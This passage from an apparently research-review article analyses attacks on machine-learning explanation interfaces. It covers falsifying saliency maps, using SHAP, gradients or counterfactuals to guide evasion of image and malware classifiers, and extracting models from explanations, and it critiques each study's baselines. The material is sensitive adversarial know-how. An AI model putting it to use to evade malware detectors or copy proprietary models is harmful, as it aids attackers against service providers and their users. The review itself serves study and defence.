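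Comparing 150 queries with 50,000 exaggerates the difference. QuScore uses a source model, which reduces the queries it needs. GenAttack, which has no source model, took a median of 11,081 queries to get a chosen label. Tamam and colleagues chose the 50,000-query budget in advance, and many of their runs stopped improving after about 25,000. An attacker without a source model might therefore need two or three times as many queries to copy a map as to get a chosen label, although nobody seems to have tested the two attacks side by side.

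### eXIAA: one blend instead of a search

In *eXIAA* (2025), Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo drop the search. Their attacker only needs the explanation map to differ from the original.

The attacker sends the original image $x$ to the service and notes the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. From a collection of images of that class, the attacker picks the one the classifier is most confident about, $\bar{x}$, and asks the service to explain it. The most positive attributions show which values of $\bar{x}$ did most to make it look like its class. The attacker blends these values faintly into the original and leaves the rest alone:

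$$\hat{x}_i = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i & \text{if } i \text{ is among the top attributions of } \bar{x} \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.06$, a pixel value of 120 in the original image and 220 in the runner-up image becomes 126. The attacker never looks at the map of the finished image, so the attack has no feedback.

The attack uses the runner-up class because the classifier already gives it some probability for the image, so a faint trace of that class should be enough to shift the attributions without changing the label. In a test on CIFAR-10, images from the runner-up class changed the attribution map at least as much as images from any other class.

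Pesce and colleagues ran the attack on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. They measured the change in a map as the sum of the absolute differences over all pixels, divided by the total of the original map. On this scale, two equally bright maps that don't overlap differ by 200%. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise to the original images. The table gives results for $\alpha = 0.06$ and the top 10% of positive attributions.

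| Network | Explainer | Map change, eXIAA | Map change, noise | Confidence change, eXIAA (points) | Confidence change, noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Gradient map | 61% | 52% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Integrated gradients | 58% | 54% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 53% | 50% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| ViT-B16 | Gradient map | 75% | 41% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| ViT-B16 | Integrated gradients | 62% | 25% | 2.6 | 0.5 |
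| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 109% | 56% | 2.4 | 0.5 |

(DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT's scores over several reference inputs.)

On the transformer, eXIAA changed the maps about twice as much as noise did. On ResNet-18, it changed them only slightly more than noise did. When Pesce and colleagues injected only the top 1% of pixels, noise changed the ResNet-18 maps more than eXIAA did at every value of $\alpha$, for both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP.

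This comparison also favours eXIAA, because the noise disturbed the classifier less and left the image more similar to the original. The paper doesn't explain how the strength of the noise was matched to $\alpha$. In the results for the top 10% at $\alpha = 0.12$, noise changed ResNet-18's maps by 65 to 73% and its confidence by 2.1 points, which is a larger change in the maps and a smaller disturbance to the prediction than eXIAA produced at $\alpha = 0.06$. On ViT-B16, comparing the two at similar changes in confidence removes most of eXIAA's advantage. With DeepLIFT SHAP, for example, both can change the map by 122%, while confidence changes by 2.9 points with eXIAA and 2.7 with noise. Noise that strong may be easier to see, so a fair test would also have to match the two on visibility.

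Gaussian noise is a weak baseline. The attack assumes that an explanation of $\bar{x}$ tells the attacker which pixels to take. A direct test would compare it with an attack that blends in the same number of randomly chosen pixels from $\bar{x}$. The difference in their results would show how much the explanation adds.

The noise results are arguably more worrying than the attack for anyone who relies on these maps, because faint random noise changed a ResNet-18 map by about half. But gradient maps are grainy, and noise may rearrange the speckles without moving the region a person would notice. The percentage doesn't show whether the map has moved from the dog to the background or still covers the dog with a different pattern of speckles.

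eXIAA makes its change in one step but needs more than one query. The attacker has to score the candidate images to find the most confident one, so a collection of 50 would take 50 queries, plus one for the original and one for the explanation. That is still about a thousandth of AttaXAI's budget, and the attacker can reuse $\bar{x}$ on other photographs with the same runner-up.

### Fooling both parts with labels alone

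Zhan and colleagues designed the Dual Black-box Adversarial Attack (DBAA) with the same goal as QuScore, to produce a wrong label with a normal-looking explanation map. DBAA works in the decision-based (label-only) setting and targets a particular wrong class. They report high success rates and IoU scores for every combination of classifier and explainer they tried, though the abstract gives no figures.

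The abstract also doesn't specify where DBAA gets its information about the map. Labels contain none, so DBAA must get it elsewhere unless it preserves the map by chance. The service might return maps along with its labels, since "decision-based" describes only the classifier's output. That would give DBAA the same kind of feedback as AttaXAI. The attacker could instead compute maps on a source model, as QuScore does. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) shows that a source model can help an attacker who sees only labels. Its attack had about five times the success rate of comparable attacks at budgets of 100 and 250 queries. However, this result is for a different attack and doesn't show how DBAA works.

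It is also possible that DBAA needs little information about the map. Many decision-based attacks end with an image very close to the original, and such a small change may leave some maps nearly unchanged.

| Attack | What the attacker reads | What changes | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttaXAI | All class scores and the map, on every query | The map, to a chosen target; the label stays | 50,000 budget, with little gain after about 25,000 in many runs |
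| eXIAA | Class scores, and the map of one other image | The map, to anything different; the label should stay | One per candidate image, plus two |
| DBAA | Labels; source of map information unknown | The label, to a chosen class; the map stays | Not given in the abstract |

AttaXAI and eXIAA both rely on the explanation interface. If a service stopped returning maps, AttaXAI would lose its feedback, and an eXIAA attacker would have to explain $\bar{x}$ on a source model and hope that the same pixels matter to the target. Whether this would hinder DBAA depends on the missing detail.

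### Who gains from a false explanation

Attackers have a much clearer motive for changing a label than for falsifying the explanation map while leaving the label correct. Pesce and colleagues give an example in which someone tampers with a patient's data so that the system still names the right disease, but the explanation points to the wrong cause and the clinician prescribes the wrong treatment. An attacker who can alter the data before the system receives it could usually do more harm by changing the diagnosis. Falsifying the map is the better choice only if somebody checks the label in another way, or if the map has a use of its own, such as showing a surgeon where to take a biopsy.

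People who submit their own data have a clearer motive. A rejected loan applicant could adjust the application until the explanation shows a protected characteristic as a reason for the rejection, and then file a complaint. But AttaXAI and eXIAA both altered photographs, while credit decisions mostly use tables of numbers.

The provider probably has the strongest motive to manipulate explanations, because it may want a biased model to look fair. Baniecki and Biecek describe several such attacks, including one where the provider substitutes a model that gives unbiased outputs on the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP use. A provider doesn't need a query attack to do this, so these cases don't show that outsiders are a threat.

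There is better evidence that false explanations can mislead people. Baniecki and Biecek's survey covers an experiment by Schneider and colleagues, in which 140 people gave 3,500 answers on whether a model had correctly judged the sentiment of a film review. Manipulated explanations deceived many participants. In a study of bail decisions by Lakkaraju and Bastani, people trusted a model less when its explanation mentioned race or gender and more when it mentioned factors relevant to bail, although all the explanations were highly faithful to the same model.

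In both studies the researchers wrote or altered the explanations directly, and the explanations concerned text or rules. Nobody has shown that a heat map altered through queries leads a professional to a worse decision. Reviewers at NeurIPS (2019), a machine-learning conference, raised the same doubt about a related attack that changes the model instead of the input. In their published review, they pointed out that parole and credit decisions don't use these image networks. They accepted the paper but called it "a teaser" whose practical importance still needed proof.

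## Using explanations to choose which features to change

An attacker who only wants a wrong label can use the explanation without having to falsify it, by changing only the pixels it highlights when querying the model. How many queries this saves depends on what the explanation contains and what the attacker would have done without it.

### What one gradient is worth

The most direct way to estimate a gradient from scores is by finite differences. The attacker changes one input value slightly, queries the service again, and divides the change in the score by the change in the value. Repeating this for every value in a 224 by 224 colour image takes 150,528 queries, plus one for the original image. If the service returns the exact gradient as its explanation, the attacker needs only one query.

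Take a model with three features and the score $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$, and suppose the service flags any input that scores above 0.3. The attacker's input is $(0.5, 0.6, 0.4)$, which scores 0.60. Raising the first feature to 0.51 gives 0.62, so its slope is $0.02/0.01 = 2$. Two more queries give the other slopes, $-1$ and $0.5$. If the attacker may move each feature by at most 0.1, the best attack lowers the first and third and raises the second:

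$$\Delta f = -0.1 \times (2 + 1 + 0.5) = -0.35$$

The score falls to 0.25 and the input gets through. A gradient explanation would have saved three queries here and 150,528 for the photograph. A deep network's gradient also changes as the attack alters the image, so ten PGD steps would take ten explanations or, without them, about 1.5 million score queries.

Black-box attacks can now succeed with far fewer queries than they once needed. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) reports that attacking one ImageNet photograph typically takes hundreds of thousands of queries. *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of only tens for the later Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, without estimating a gradient or reading an explanation. When any wrong label will do, even a perfect gradient can therefore save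 only tens of queries on average. Explanations can save more where unguided attacks still need many queries, for example when the attacker needs a particular label or may change only a few pixels.

### What partial explanations leave out

A service may return much less information than the gradient. If it returns only the absolute values, $(2, 1, 0.5)$ in the example, the attacker has to choose among eight combinations of directions, and only one lowers the score by the full 0.35. A random guess is as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

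The attacker can find a direction by moving one feature and checking the score. The ranking shows which features deserve a query: the first is worth 0.2 of the possible 0.35, and the third only 0.05. But checking every feature would take as many queries as finite differences. (In this tiny case there is a shortcut. Raising all three features by 0.1 raises the score by 0.15, and only one combination of signs gives that total. With 150,528 values, far too many combinations give nearly the same total.)

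A coarse heat map hides differences between neighbouring features. Suppose the map has one cell for the first two features and shows their average slope, 0.5. An attacker who trusts it lowers all three features, but the score falls by only 0.15 because lowering the second feature raises it. A cell in a 14 by 14 CAM map, stretched over the photograph, covers 256 pixels, or 768 colour values, some of which may need to increase while others decrease.

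Showing only the top features hinders the attacker less, as long as the list includes their signs. Changing the top feature alone would lower the score by 0.2, and changing the top two would lower it by 0.3. In an image, however, importance may be spread over thousands of pixels, and a short list would then leave out most of it.

The sign of an attribution also does not always show whether to raise or lower a feature. In a linear model, for example, a feature with a positive weight has a negative SHAP value whenever it is below average, so the attacker needs to know the average as well as the sign. Yes-or-no features avoid this problem because they can change in only one direction. If "the program contacts a remote server" counts towards "malware", the attacker removes that behaviour.

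### Reading the map from the target

In *XSub*, Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024) assume that the service returns SHAP values with its predictions. Their attacker collects images from another class, asks the service to explain them, and keeps the one with the highest single SHAP value as the "golden sample". The attacker then replaces the $K$ most important pixels of the image under attack with the $K$ most important pixels of the golden sample. The attacker can reuse the golden sample, so each new image takes a small, fixed number of queries.

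On CIFAR-10, swapping one pixel changed the label of about 10% of images. Vu and colleagues raised this to almost 80% by amplifying the swap. If the original value is $x$ and the golden sample's is $g$, the new value is

$$x' = x - \alpha x + \beta g$$

An ordinary swap has $\alpha = \beta = 1$. The best one-pixel result used $\alpha = 100$ and $\beta = 1$, which turns $x = 0.8$ and $g = 0.6$ into $-78.6$ on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An ordinary image file can't store that value, and a service that clipped inputs to this scale would turn it into a black pixel.

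A number this extreme might also disrupt the network wherever the attacker put it. Vu and colleagues didn't try the amplified change on a random pixel, so we can't tell how much the SHAP values contributed. Their comparison with an earlier attack, which had a 28.87% success rate, doesn't help because that attack was also guided by explanations.

*GreedyPixel* is a much better comparison, although Wang and colleagues weren't studying explanation interfaces. The attack changes one pixel at a time, in an order set by a priority map. The map adds up the absolute gradients of a pixel's three colour values, so it doesn't show whether to raise or lower each value. The attack therefore tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering red, green and blue by 4 levels, and keeps the best one if it brings the target model closer to a mistake. At eight queries per pixel, a budget of 20,000 queries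 covers 2,500 of a photograph's 50,176 pixels.

With the pixels in random order, the attack succeeded on 55% of photographs against ResNet-50 and used an average of 14,149 queries. With the order taken from the target's own gradient, it succeeded on 86% and used 7,826, or 45% fewer. Wang and colleagues class this as a white-box test, but the attack uses the gradient only to rank pixels. A service that returned an unsigned gradient map would give away much the same ranking in one query. (The match isn't exact, because their gradient compares the correct class with its strongest competitor, while an explanation usually covers one class.)

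The attacker would have saved more queries if the map had shown signs, meaning the right direction to change every colour. They could then have tried one change per pixel instead of eight, cutting 7,826 queries to about 1,000. They could also have changed all the pixels at once, as PGD does.

### Guidance from a source model, the image or the attacker's own queries

Much of this benefit disappears when the map comes from another network. Wang and colleagues also ordered the pixels using three source models, and the attack averaged 13,152 to 13,563 queries and succeeded 58 to 60% of the time. Even the best source model saved only about a sixth as many queries as the target's own gradient. These source models were adversarially trained, and an ordinary network similar to ResNet-50 might have done better. *Copy and Paste* (2019), which builds starting images for a label-only attack from the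 salient patches of other photographs, also notes that saliency maps are specific to a model and may not carry over to another.

The Saliency Attack of Dai and colleagues chooses which part of an image to change using a map from a salient-object detector, a separate network that marks the main object in a photograph. The attack divides the marked region into blocks, tries making each block brighter or darker, and then splits the most influential block into smaller ones. Because the map doesn't rely on an explanation of any classifier, making it requires no queries to the target, and hiding the target's explanations would not affect it.

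Dai and colleagues ran the same search with and without the map on 1,000 photographs, using Inception-v3 as the target. Within the salient region, the attack averaged 1,958 queries and succeeded on 93.6% of images. Over the whole image, it averaged 2,563 queries and succeeded on 95.5%. When they confined it to the background, it needed 3,128 queries and succeeded on 78.2%. Using the map to locate the object therefore saved about a quarter of the queries but slightly lowered the success rate. A classifier's own explanation might save more, but they didn't test one.

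BlackCAtt, the tool from Navaratnarajah and colleagues, builds its map of relevant pixels by covering parts of the image and checking whether the target still detects the object. In 62% of cases, some of the minimal set of pixels it attacked lay outside the detector's bounding box, so an attacker who targeted only the box would miss them.

They then ran three standard score-based attacks on the YOLO detector, with and without restricting them to this set. For Sparse-RS, which changes a small number of pixels, using the map reduced the average number of queries needed to make an object disappear from 432 to 268, but also lowered the success rate from 77% to 64%. Making the map takes about 2,125 calls to the model. Even if the attacker splits those calls among three different attacks on the same image, the guided attack needs about 976 queries, more than twice as many as the unguided one.

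BlackCAtt's main advantage is stealth. Navaratnarajah and colleagues report that with Square Attack, the share of the image that changes falls from 99% to 7%, with a similar success rate. An attacker who worries more about a person noticing the changes than about a query limit may accept the extra queries. If the service returned the map, the attacker would not need the 2,125 calls to compute it.

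### Malware and intrusion detectors

The sign of a feature's attribution matters most clearly in malware detection. In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) examined attacks on seven malware classifiers and one classifier of handwritten digits. They first ran the attacks without guidance, then used LIME or SHAP to check each change. On average, 36% of the changes pushed the classifier towards the correct label, although the attacks often succeeded.

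They then used the explanations to choose which features to change, altering only those that supported the correct label. The classifiers' accuracy under attack fell by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. For the logistic regression model trained on records of program behaviour, accuracy fell from 22% to zero. The additional drop was largest, at 29 points, for a tree-based model trained on features of Windows program files, and only 0.4 points for a neural network trained on the same features. The unguided attack had already reduced that network's accuracy to 12%, and few of the attack's changes had moved it towards the correct label.

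This is a matched test of success but not of query count, because Amich and Eshete don't report how many queries the attacker would need to compute the explanations. They also change the numbers that describe a program, not the program itself. A real attacker would have to produce working malware with those numbers, which may be impossible for some features.

*Mate! Are You Really Aware?* (2021) presents a framework for testing malware detectors that uses SHAP values to choose which features to change. The tester computes SHAP values for many programs and favours features whose SHAP values vary widely and often point towards "malware". For each chosen feature, the tester picks the feature value with the most negative SHAP value, which is the one that looks most harmless. The tester includes the change in the attack only if they can manipulate that feature.

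*Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) creates adversarial examples without using the target's explanations and relies on transfer between models. "Explainable" in the title refers to its use of ideas from cooperative game theory to explain why these examples exist and why they transfer, not to exploiting an explanation interface.

### How much of the saving comes from the explanation

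The table shows the experiments that ran the same attack with and without guidance. The experiments differ in targets, limits and goals, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Attack | Origin of the map | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel, ResNet-50 | The target's gradient | 14,149 queries, 55% success | 7,826 queries, 86% success |
| GreedyPixel, ResNet-50 | A source model | 14,149 queries, 55% success | 13,152–13,563 queries, 58–60% success |
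| Saliency Attack, Inception-v3 | A salient-object detector | 2,563 queries, 96% success | 1,958 queries, 94% success |
| Sparse-RS, removing a YOLO detection | The attacker's probing | 432 queries, 77% success | 268 queries plus about 2,125 for the map, 64% success |
| Malware and digit classifiers | LIME or SHAP, run by the attacker | 21% average accuracy left | 8% average accuracy left |

Only the comparison using the target's gradient comes close to isolating how much an explanation interface helps an attacker. It suggests that an unsigned map reduces the number of queries a pixel-by-pixel attack needs by almost half. The true reduction may be larger, because the averages seem to count every failed attack as 20,000 queries, and the unguided attack failed more often. Even with the map, however, GreedyPixel needs far more queries than Square Attack, which an attacker could use instead if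 the changes didn't have to be sparse.

No study here measures how many queries a signed gradient from a real explanation interface saves over the best unguided attack. The theoretical saving of 150,528 queries per gradient is correct, but it is relative to a method that a competent attacker would avoid.

The controlled comparison that Oksuz and colleagues call for would be easy to set up here. Researchers could run the same attack with the returned map, a shuffled copy of that map, and a map from a salient-object detector. Comparing the returned map with the shuffled copy would show whether the location of the important pixels matters, and comparing it with the detector's map would show whether the classifier's explanation adds anything to what is visible in the photograph.

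### Counterfactuals already cross the boundary

A heat map leaves the attacker to work out what to change, whereas a counterfactual explanation hands over an input that already gets a different decision. In the three-feature example, the service might answer that it would not have flagged the input if the first feature had been 0.34. That input scores 0.28, below the threshold of 0.3. An attacker who controls the first feature can submit it straight away, even if the service never reveals a score. (Counterfactuals are also useful for copying a model.)

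Whether this counts as an adversarial example depends partly on how much the attacker may change each feature. The counterfactual changes one feature by 0.16, which exceeds the limit of 0.1 per feature. The gradient attack stays within the limit by changing all three features.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for producing the two are equivalent. They also derive upper bounds on how far apart the solutions can be, and check these on real data. The linear example shows why the methods can agree. If both look for the nearest point with a score of 0.3, using ordinary straight-line distance, both make the change

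$$\delta = -\frac{f(x) - 0.3}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w = -\frac{0.3}{5.25}\,(2, -1, 0.5) \approx (-0.114,\ 0.057,\ -0.029)$$

where $w$ is the list of weights. The arithmetic is the same whether the purpose is to explain the decision or to evade it.

Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the two still differ in their relation to the true label and in how much tolerance they allow on distance. An adversarial example has to make the model wrong, as when it labels a photograph of a dog "cat" after some pixels are altered. A counterfactual explanation doesn't have to do this. If it tells a loan applicant that an income of 45,000 would lead to approval, and the applicant's income really rises to that level, approving the loan may be the correct decision. An attacker can also accept any change small enough to escape notice,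 whereas the applicant would have reason to complain if a much smaller rise in income would have been enough.

Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent but differ in what the changes mean. "Your income was too low" is an explanation because people understand income. A list of 10,000 pixel changes explains nothing to most people, even if those changes produce the new label just as reliably. Browne and Swift conclude that good explanations of deep networks will require ways to interpret what the hidden layers represent.

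These distinctions help in judging explanations, but they give a service little protection. A fraudster who reports an income of 45,000 while earning 30,000 gets the same approval as an honest applicant who earns 45,000. Making counterfactuals realistic may even help the fraudster, who also needs changes that are possible and look ordinary. The fraudster's main obstacle is any check the service makes on the facts in the application.

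Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) connect explanations to adversarial examples in another way, through what Navaratnarajah and colleagues describe as a generalised form of hitting set duality. In their work, an explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision, and a counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees a different one. Every explanation must conflict with every counterexample on the value of at least one feature, since otherwise one input could satisfy both and receive two decisions.

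Suppose a bank approves anyone with a high income who also has either a clean credit record or a guarantor. "High income and clean record" guarantees approval, and so does "high income and guarantor". A change must make both combinations false to guarantee a refusal. Removing the high income does this, as does removing both the clean record and the guarantor. Someone who knew only the explanation "high income and clean record" might remove the clean record and find that an applicant with a guarantor still gets the loan.

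BlackCAtt may have the same problem. It attacks a single set of pixels that is sufficient for a detection, and Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that some attacks fail because the image contains other sufficient sets. Their sets are sufficient only when the remaining pixels have a chosen masking value, so the logical result doesn't apply exactly, but it does show why one correct explanation may not be enough for an attacker.

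None of these papers on counterfactuals measures how many queries an evasion attack saves by starting from one. The saving could be substantial for label-only attacks on images, which often start from a picture of the target class and gradually move it towards the original. The attack in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) needed an average of 251 queries to close 60% of that distance, compared with 845 for the next fastest attack tested. It preserves the edges in the starting picture and changes the smoother areas first, without using any explanation. If a service returned a nearby counterfactual image, the attacker could skip most of this stage with one query.

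## Copying a model from its explanations

Planning every change by querying the target is slow, so an attacker can first copy the model and plan the changes on the copy. Model extraction means training or computing such a copy from the target's answers to queries. Some attackers want a copy that does the task well, so that they can stop paying for the service. Others want one that gives the same answers as the target, including its mistakes. The usual measure for the second goal is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the target agree.

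### Finding hidden units from gradients

Milli and colleagues, who can copy a linear model from one gradient, extend the idea to a network with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\ 0)$$

Each unit has a direction $A_i$ of length one and an output weight $w_i$. It is on when $A_i \cdot x$ is positive and off otherwise, so the gradient at $x$ is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the units that are on. The gradient changes only at a kink, where a unit switches on or off, and it jumps by plus or minus that unit's $w_iA_i$.

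An attacker wants to copy a network with two inputs and two hidden units, $f(x) = 2\max(x_1, 0) - 5\max(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2,\ 0)$. The attacker asks for the gradient at two points and gets $(2, 0)$ at $(1, -2)$ and $(-1, -4)$ at $(1, 2)$, so at least one unit switches between them. The midpoint $(1, 0)$ also returns $(-1, -4)$, so the switch is in the lower half. The next midpoint, $(1, -1)$, returns $(2, 0)$. Ten more halvings narrow the gap to about 0.001, and a gap that small is very unlikely to contain more than one switch. The gradients on the two sides differ by $(-3, -4)$, which has length 5 and is parallel to $(0.6, 0.8)$. This gives the second unit's output weight and direction, but not their signs.

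The attacker can't yet tell whether this unit switched on or its mirror image, with direction $(-0.6, -0.8)$, switched off. After finding all $h$ units, Milli and colleagues resolve this by solving $2h$ linear equations in the network's outputs. The whole procedure takes on the order of $h \log h$ queries, however many inputs the network has. With scores alone, the attacker would have to estimate each gradient by finite differences, which multiplies the query count by the number of inputs. The proof assumes that the directions $A_i$ are linearly independent, so it doesn't cover networks with more hidden units than inputs.

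For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues use a simpler method without a guarantee. They train a copy to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on predictions alone needed 1,000 queries.

Most of this hundredfold reduction in queries probably comes from the size of the replies. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 predictions over ten digits contain 10,000. Each gradient query therefore returns many more numbers than a prediction query, but those numbers are not obviously more informative individually. If a provider caps requests at 1,000 a day, an attacker could make 100 such copies a day from gradients but only one from predictions.

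Gradients reduced the number of queries less for larger networks. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10, they cut the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of about ten. The attacker's choice of network also mattered. Gradients still cut queries by a factor of ten when the attacker used a VGG11 to copy a ResNet-18, but they helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

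Gradients helped most when the attacker had no suitable images. Milli and colleagues also queried the MNIST network with random noise. Ten gradient queries produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 prediction queries produced one with 71%.

### MEGEX: copying without any images

Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, also assume that the attacker has no images, but they replace the random noise with a generator, a second network that learns to produce useful queries. The generator looks for images on which the copy and the target disagree, and the copy then learns to agree on them. If $f$ is the target, $\hat f$ the copy, $G$ the generator and $z$ its random input, the two networks compete over

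$$\min_{\hat f}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\ell(\hat f(G(z)),\, f(G(z)))\bigr]$$

To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the disagreement $\ell$ changes with each pixel of a generated image $x$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x \ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat f}\,\nabla_x \hat f(x) + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f}\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

The attacker can compute every term except $\nabla_x f(x)$, the target model's gradient. Earlier data-free attacks estimated this gradient from extra queries, while MEGEX obtains it from the explanation interface.

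Oksuz and colleagues give the CIFAR-10 results from a later version of this work. The target was a ResNet-34 with an accuracy of about 95.5%. The attack without explanations reached 81% accuracy after 20 million queries. MEGEX reached the same accuracy after 2.5 million queries, and 92% after 20 million.

The eightfold reduction in queries may be overstated, because it depends on how well Miura and colleagues reproduced the older attack. The paper that introduced that attack reported 88.1% accuracy at 20 million queries, so the original version presumably passed 81% before that point. Even 2.5 million queries is 50 for every photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set. An attacker who can collect even a few thousand relevant photographs would have little reason to use this method.

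### Why smoothed gradients can help less

Services often process a gradient before displaying it. SmoothGrad, for example, adds random noise to several copies of an image and averages their gradients, which makes the resulting map less grainy. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between copying from SmoothGrad maps and copying from plain gradients.

*MEGEX* (Miura, Shibahara and Yanai, 2022), a follow-up under the same name, reports that on CIFAR-10 the attack worked much better with plain gradients than with SmoothGrad maps. With plain gradients, it did about as well as an attack with full access to the target. With SmoothGrad maps averaged over 25 noisy copies of the input, the attacker's model reached only about 60% accuracy, and with 1 or 10 copies it reached about 40%.

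More averaging therefore improved the attack, which suggests that the noise had weakened it. A map made from one noisy copy of an image is the exact gradient of a slightly different image, and averaging over many copies cancels part of the error. The two studies probably disagree because they use gradients differently. Milli and colleagues fit the copied model to gradients at real images, where a smoothed gradient is still informative. MEGEX uses the gradient to steer the generator, so an error at one step leads to worse queries at the next.

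The same paper tries to recover plain gradients from integrated gradients. With a black baseline, the integral for an image $x$ and the integral for a slightly brighter image $(1+\alpha)x$ follow the same path, except that the second goes a little further. The difference between them therefore depends only on the gradient near $x$:

$$\frac{\text{IG}_i((1+\alpha)x) - \text{IG}_i(x)}{\alpha\, x_i} \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

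In the one-variable network from the first section, the integrated gradient at 0.5 is 0.5, and at 0.55 it is 0.55. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula gives $0.05/(0.1 \times 0.5) = 1$, which is the correct slope.

On CIFAR-10 this attack did no better than the weakest SmoothGrad version. Miura and colleagues attribute the failure to deep networks having linear pieces so small that even a tiny brightening moves the input out of its piece. But their printed formula omits the division by $x_i$, so it returns the gradient multiplied by the pixel value. They also set $\alpha$ to $10^{-8}$. If the program ran in single precision, the default in the software they used, it would have rounded $1 + 10^{-8}$ to 1, and the two explanations would have been identical. The result is therefore weak evidence that integrated gradients protect a model. The attack also failed in the 2022 experiments on Fashion-MNIST,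 a set of small clothing pictures, but Oksuz and colleagues report that integrated gradients were useful there in the later version.

The 2022 experiments also included photographs of house numbers. Every version of the attack succeeded on them, even one that never trained the generator, so the explanations may have added nothing on such an easy task.

Hiding the gradient doesn't fully prevent this kind of copying either. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) divides each image into patches of similar pixels, changes one patch at a time and uses the target model's outputs to estimate an average gradient for each patch. An image with 100 patches needs roughly 100 queries, far fewer than estimating the gradient for every pixel separately would take.

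### What one counterfactual reveals about a linear model

A gradient gives a model's slope, while a counterfactual gives a point on or near the decision boundary. Suppose a lender approves an applicant when $3x_1 + 4x_2 \ge 25$, where $x_1$ measures income and $x_2$ credit history. The attacker submits $(1, 3)$, which scores 15, and the lender refuses the loan. If the service returns the nearest approved point by straight-line distance, the attacker receives $(2.2, 4.6)$, which scores exactly 25.

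The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the suggested change, $(1.2, 1.6)$, points in the same direction as the weights $(3, 4)$. The boundary passes through $(2.2, 4.6)$. The attacker now knows the whole decision rule from one query.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one counterfactual is enough to extract a linear model with any number of features if the distance measure is differentiable. With other measures, the attack needs up to $p+1$ counterfactuals for $p$ features. If the lender measures distance by adding up the changes to each feature, the smallest change that gains ten points is to raise $x_2$ alone, and the answer becomes $(1, 5.5)$. This shows that $x_2$ has the larger weight but not by how much. A second query from $(3, 1)$ returns $(3, 4)$, and the line through the two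 answers is the boundary.

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* recommends a distance of this second kind, which favours counterfactuals that change few features. These are the easiest for an applicant to follow, and they also reveal less about the model per query. But the protection is slight, since an attacker would need at most 21 counterfactuals to copy a model with 20 features.

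A service may also return robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough beyond the boundary to remain valid after small changes. The attacker must then also send ordinary label queries, which doubles the total. Otto and colleagues assume that the service always returns the exact optimum and that features can take any real value. Real applications have whole-number and categorical features, so the query counts are best read as applying to an ideal interface. They point out that banks often have to use simple models for regulatory reasons, so linear models are relevant in practice.

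### Training a copy on both sides of the boundary

To copy a neural network, an attacker can use counterfactuals as extra training data. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) sent ordinary records to the target model, collected a label and a counterfactual for each, and trained a copy on all of them. Their targets were small neural networks that predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult Income), whether an offender will reoffend (COMPAS), and whether a credit-card customer will default (Default Credit). They compared this copy with one trained on labels alone.

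| Data | Fidelity, 1,000 queries with counterfactuals | Fidelity, labels only | Queries, labels only | Accuracy of the labels-only copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 94–95% | 81% | 8,059 | 76.06% |
| COMPAS | 92–94% | 71–85% | 1,192 | 61–65% |
| Default Credit | 98–99% | 89% | 4,948 | 77.86% |

The comparison is less decisive than it looks because the labels-only copies seem to have failed to train. About 76% of the people in Adult Income earn $50,000 or less, and about 78% of the customers in Default Credit don't default. A model that gave everyone the more common answer would have almost exactly the accuracies in the last column. The baseline scores for these two datasets are also identical to two decimal places whether or not the attacker knew the target's architecture, which would be unlikely if the copies had learned anything.

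A constant answer therefore probably agrees with the Adult Income target 81% of the time. An attacker who knew nothing about the data distribution and sent uniformly random records reached 84 to 86% fidelity after 1,000 queries. That is only three to five points better than a constant answer, although Aïvodji and colleagues present it as better than a traditional attack with eight times as many labels. The 94 to 95% fidelity for an attacker with realistic records is much more substantial.

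Their attack can put the copy's boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the lender's counterfactuals overshoot the boundary slightly and reach a score of 26, so that the counterfactual for $(1, 3)$ is $(2.32, 4.76)$. A copy trained on one refused point with a score of 15 and one approved point with a score of 26 will tend to put its boundary halfway between them, at 20.5. It will then approve many people the lender refuses.

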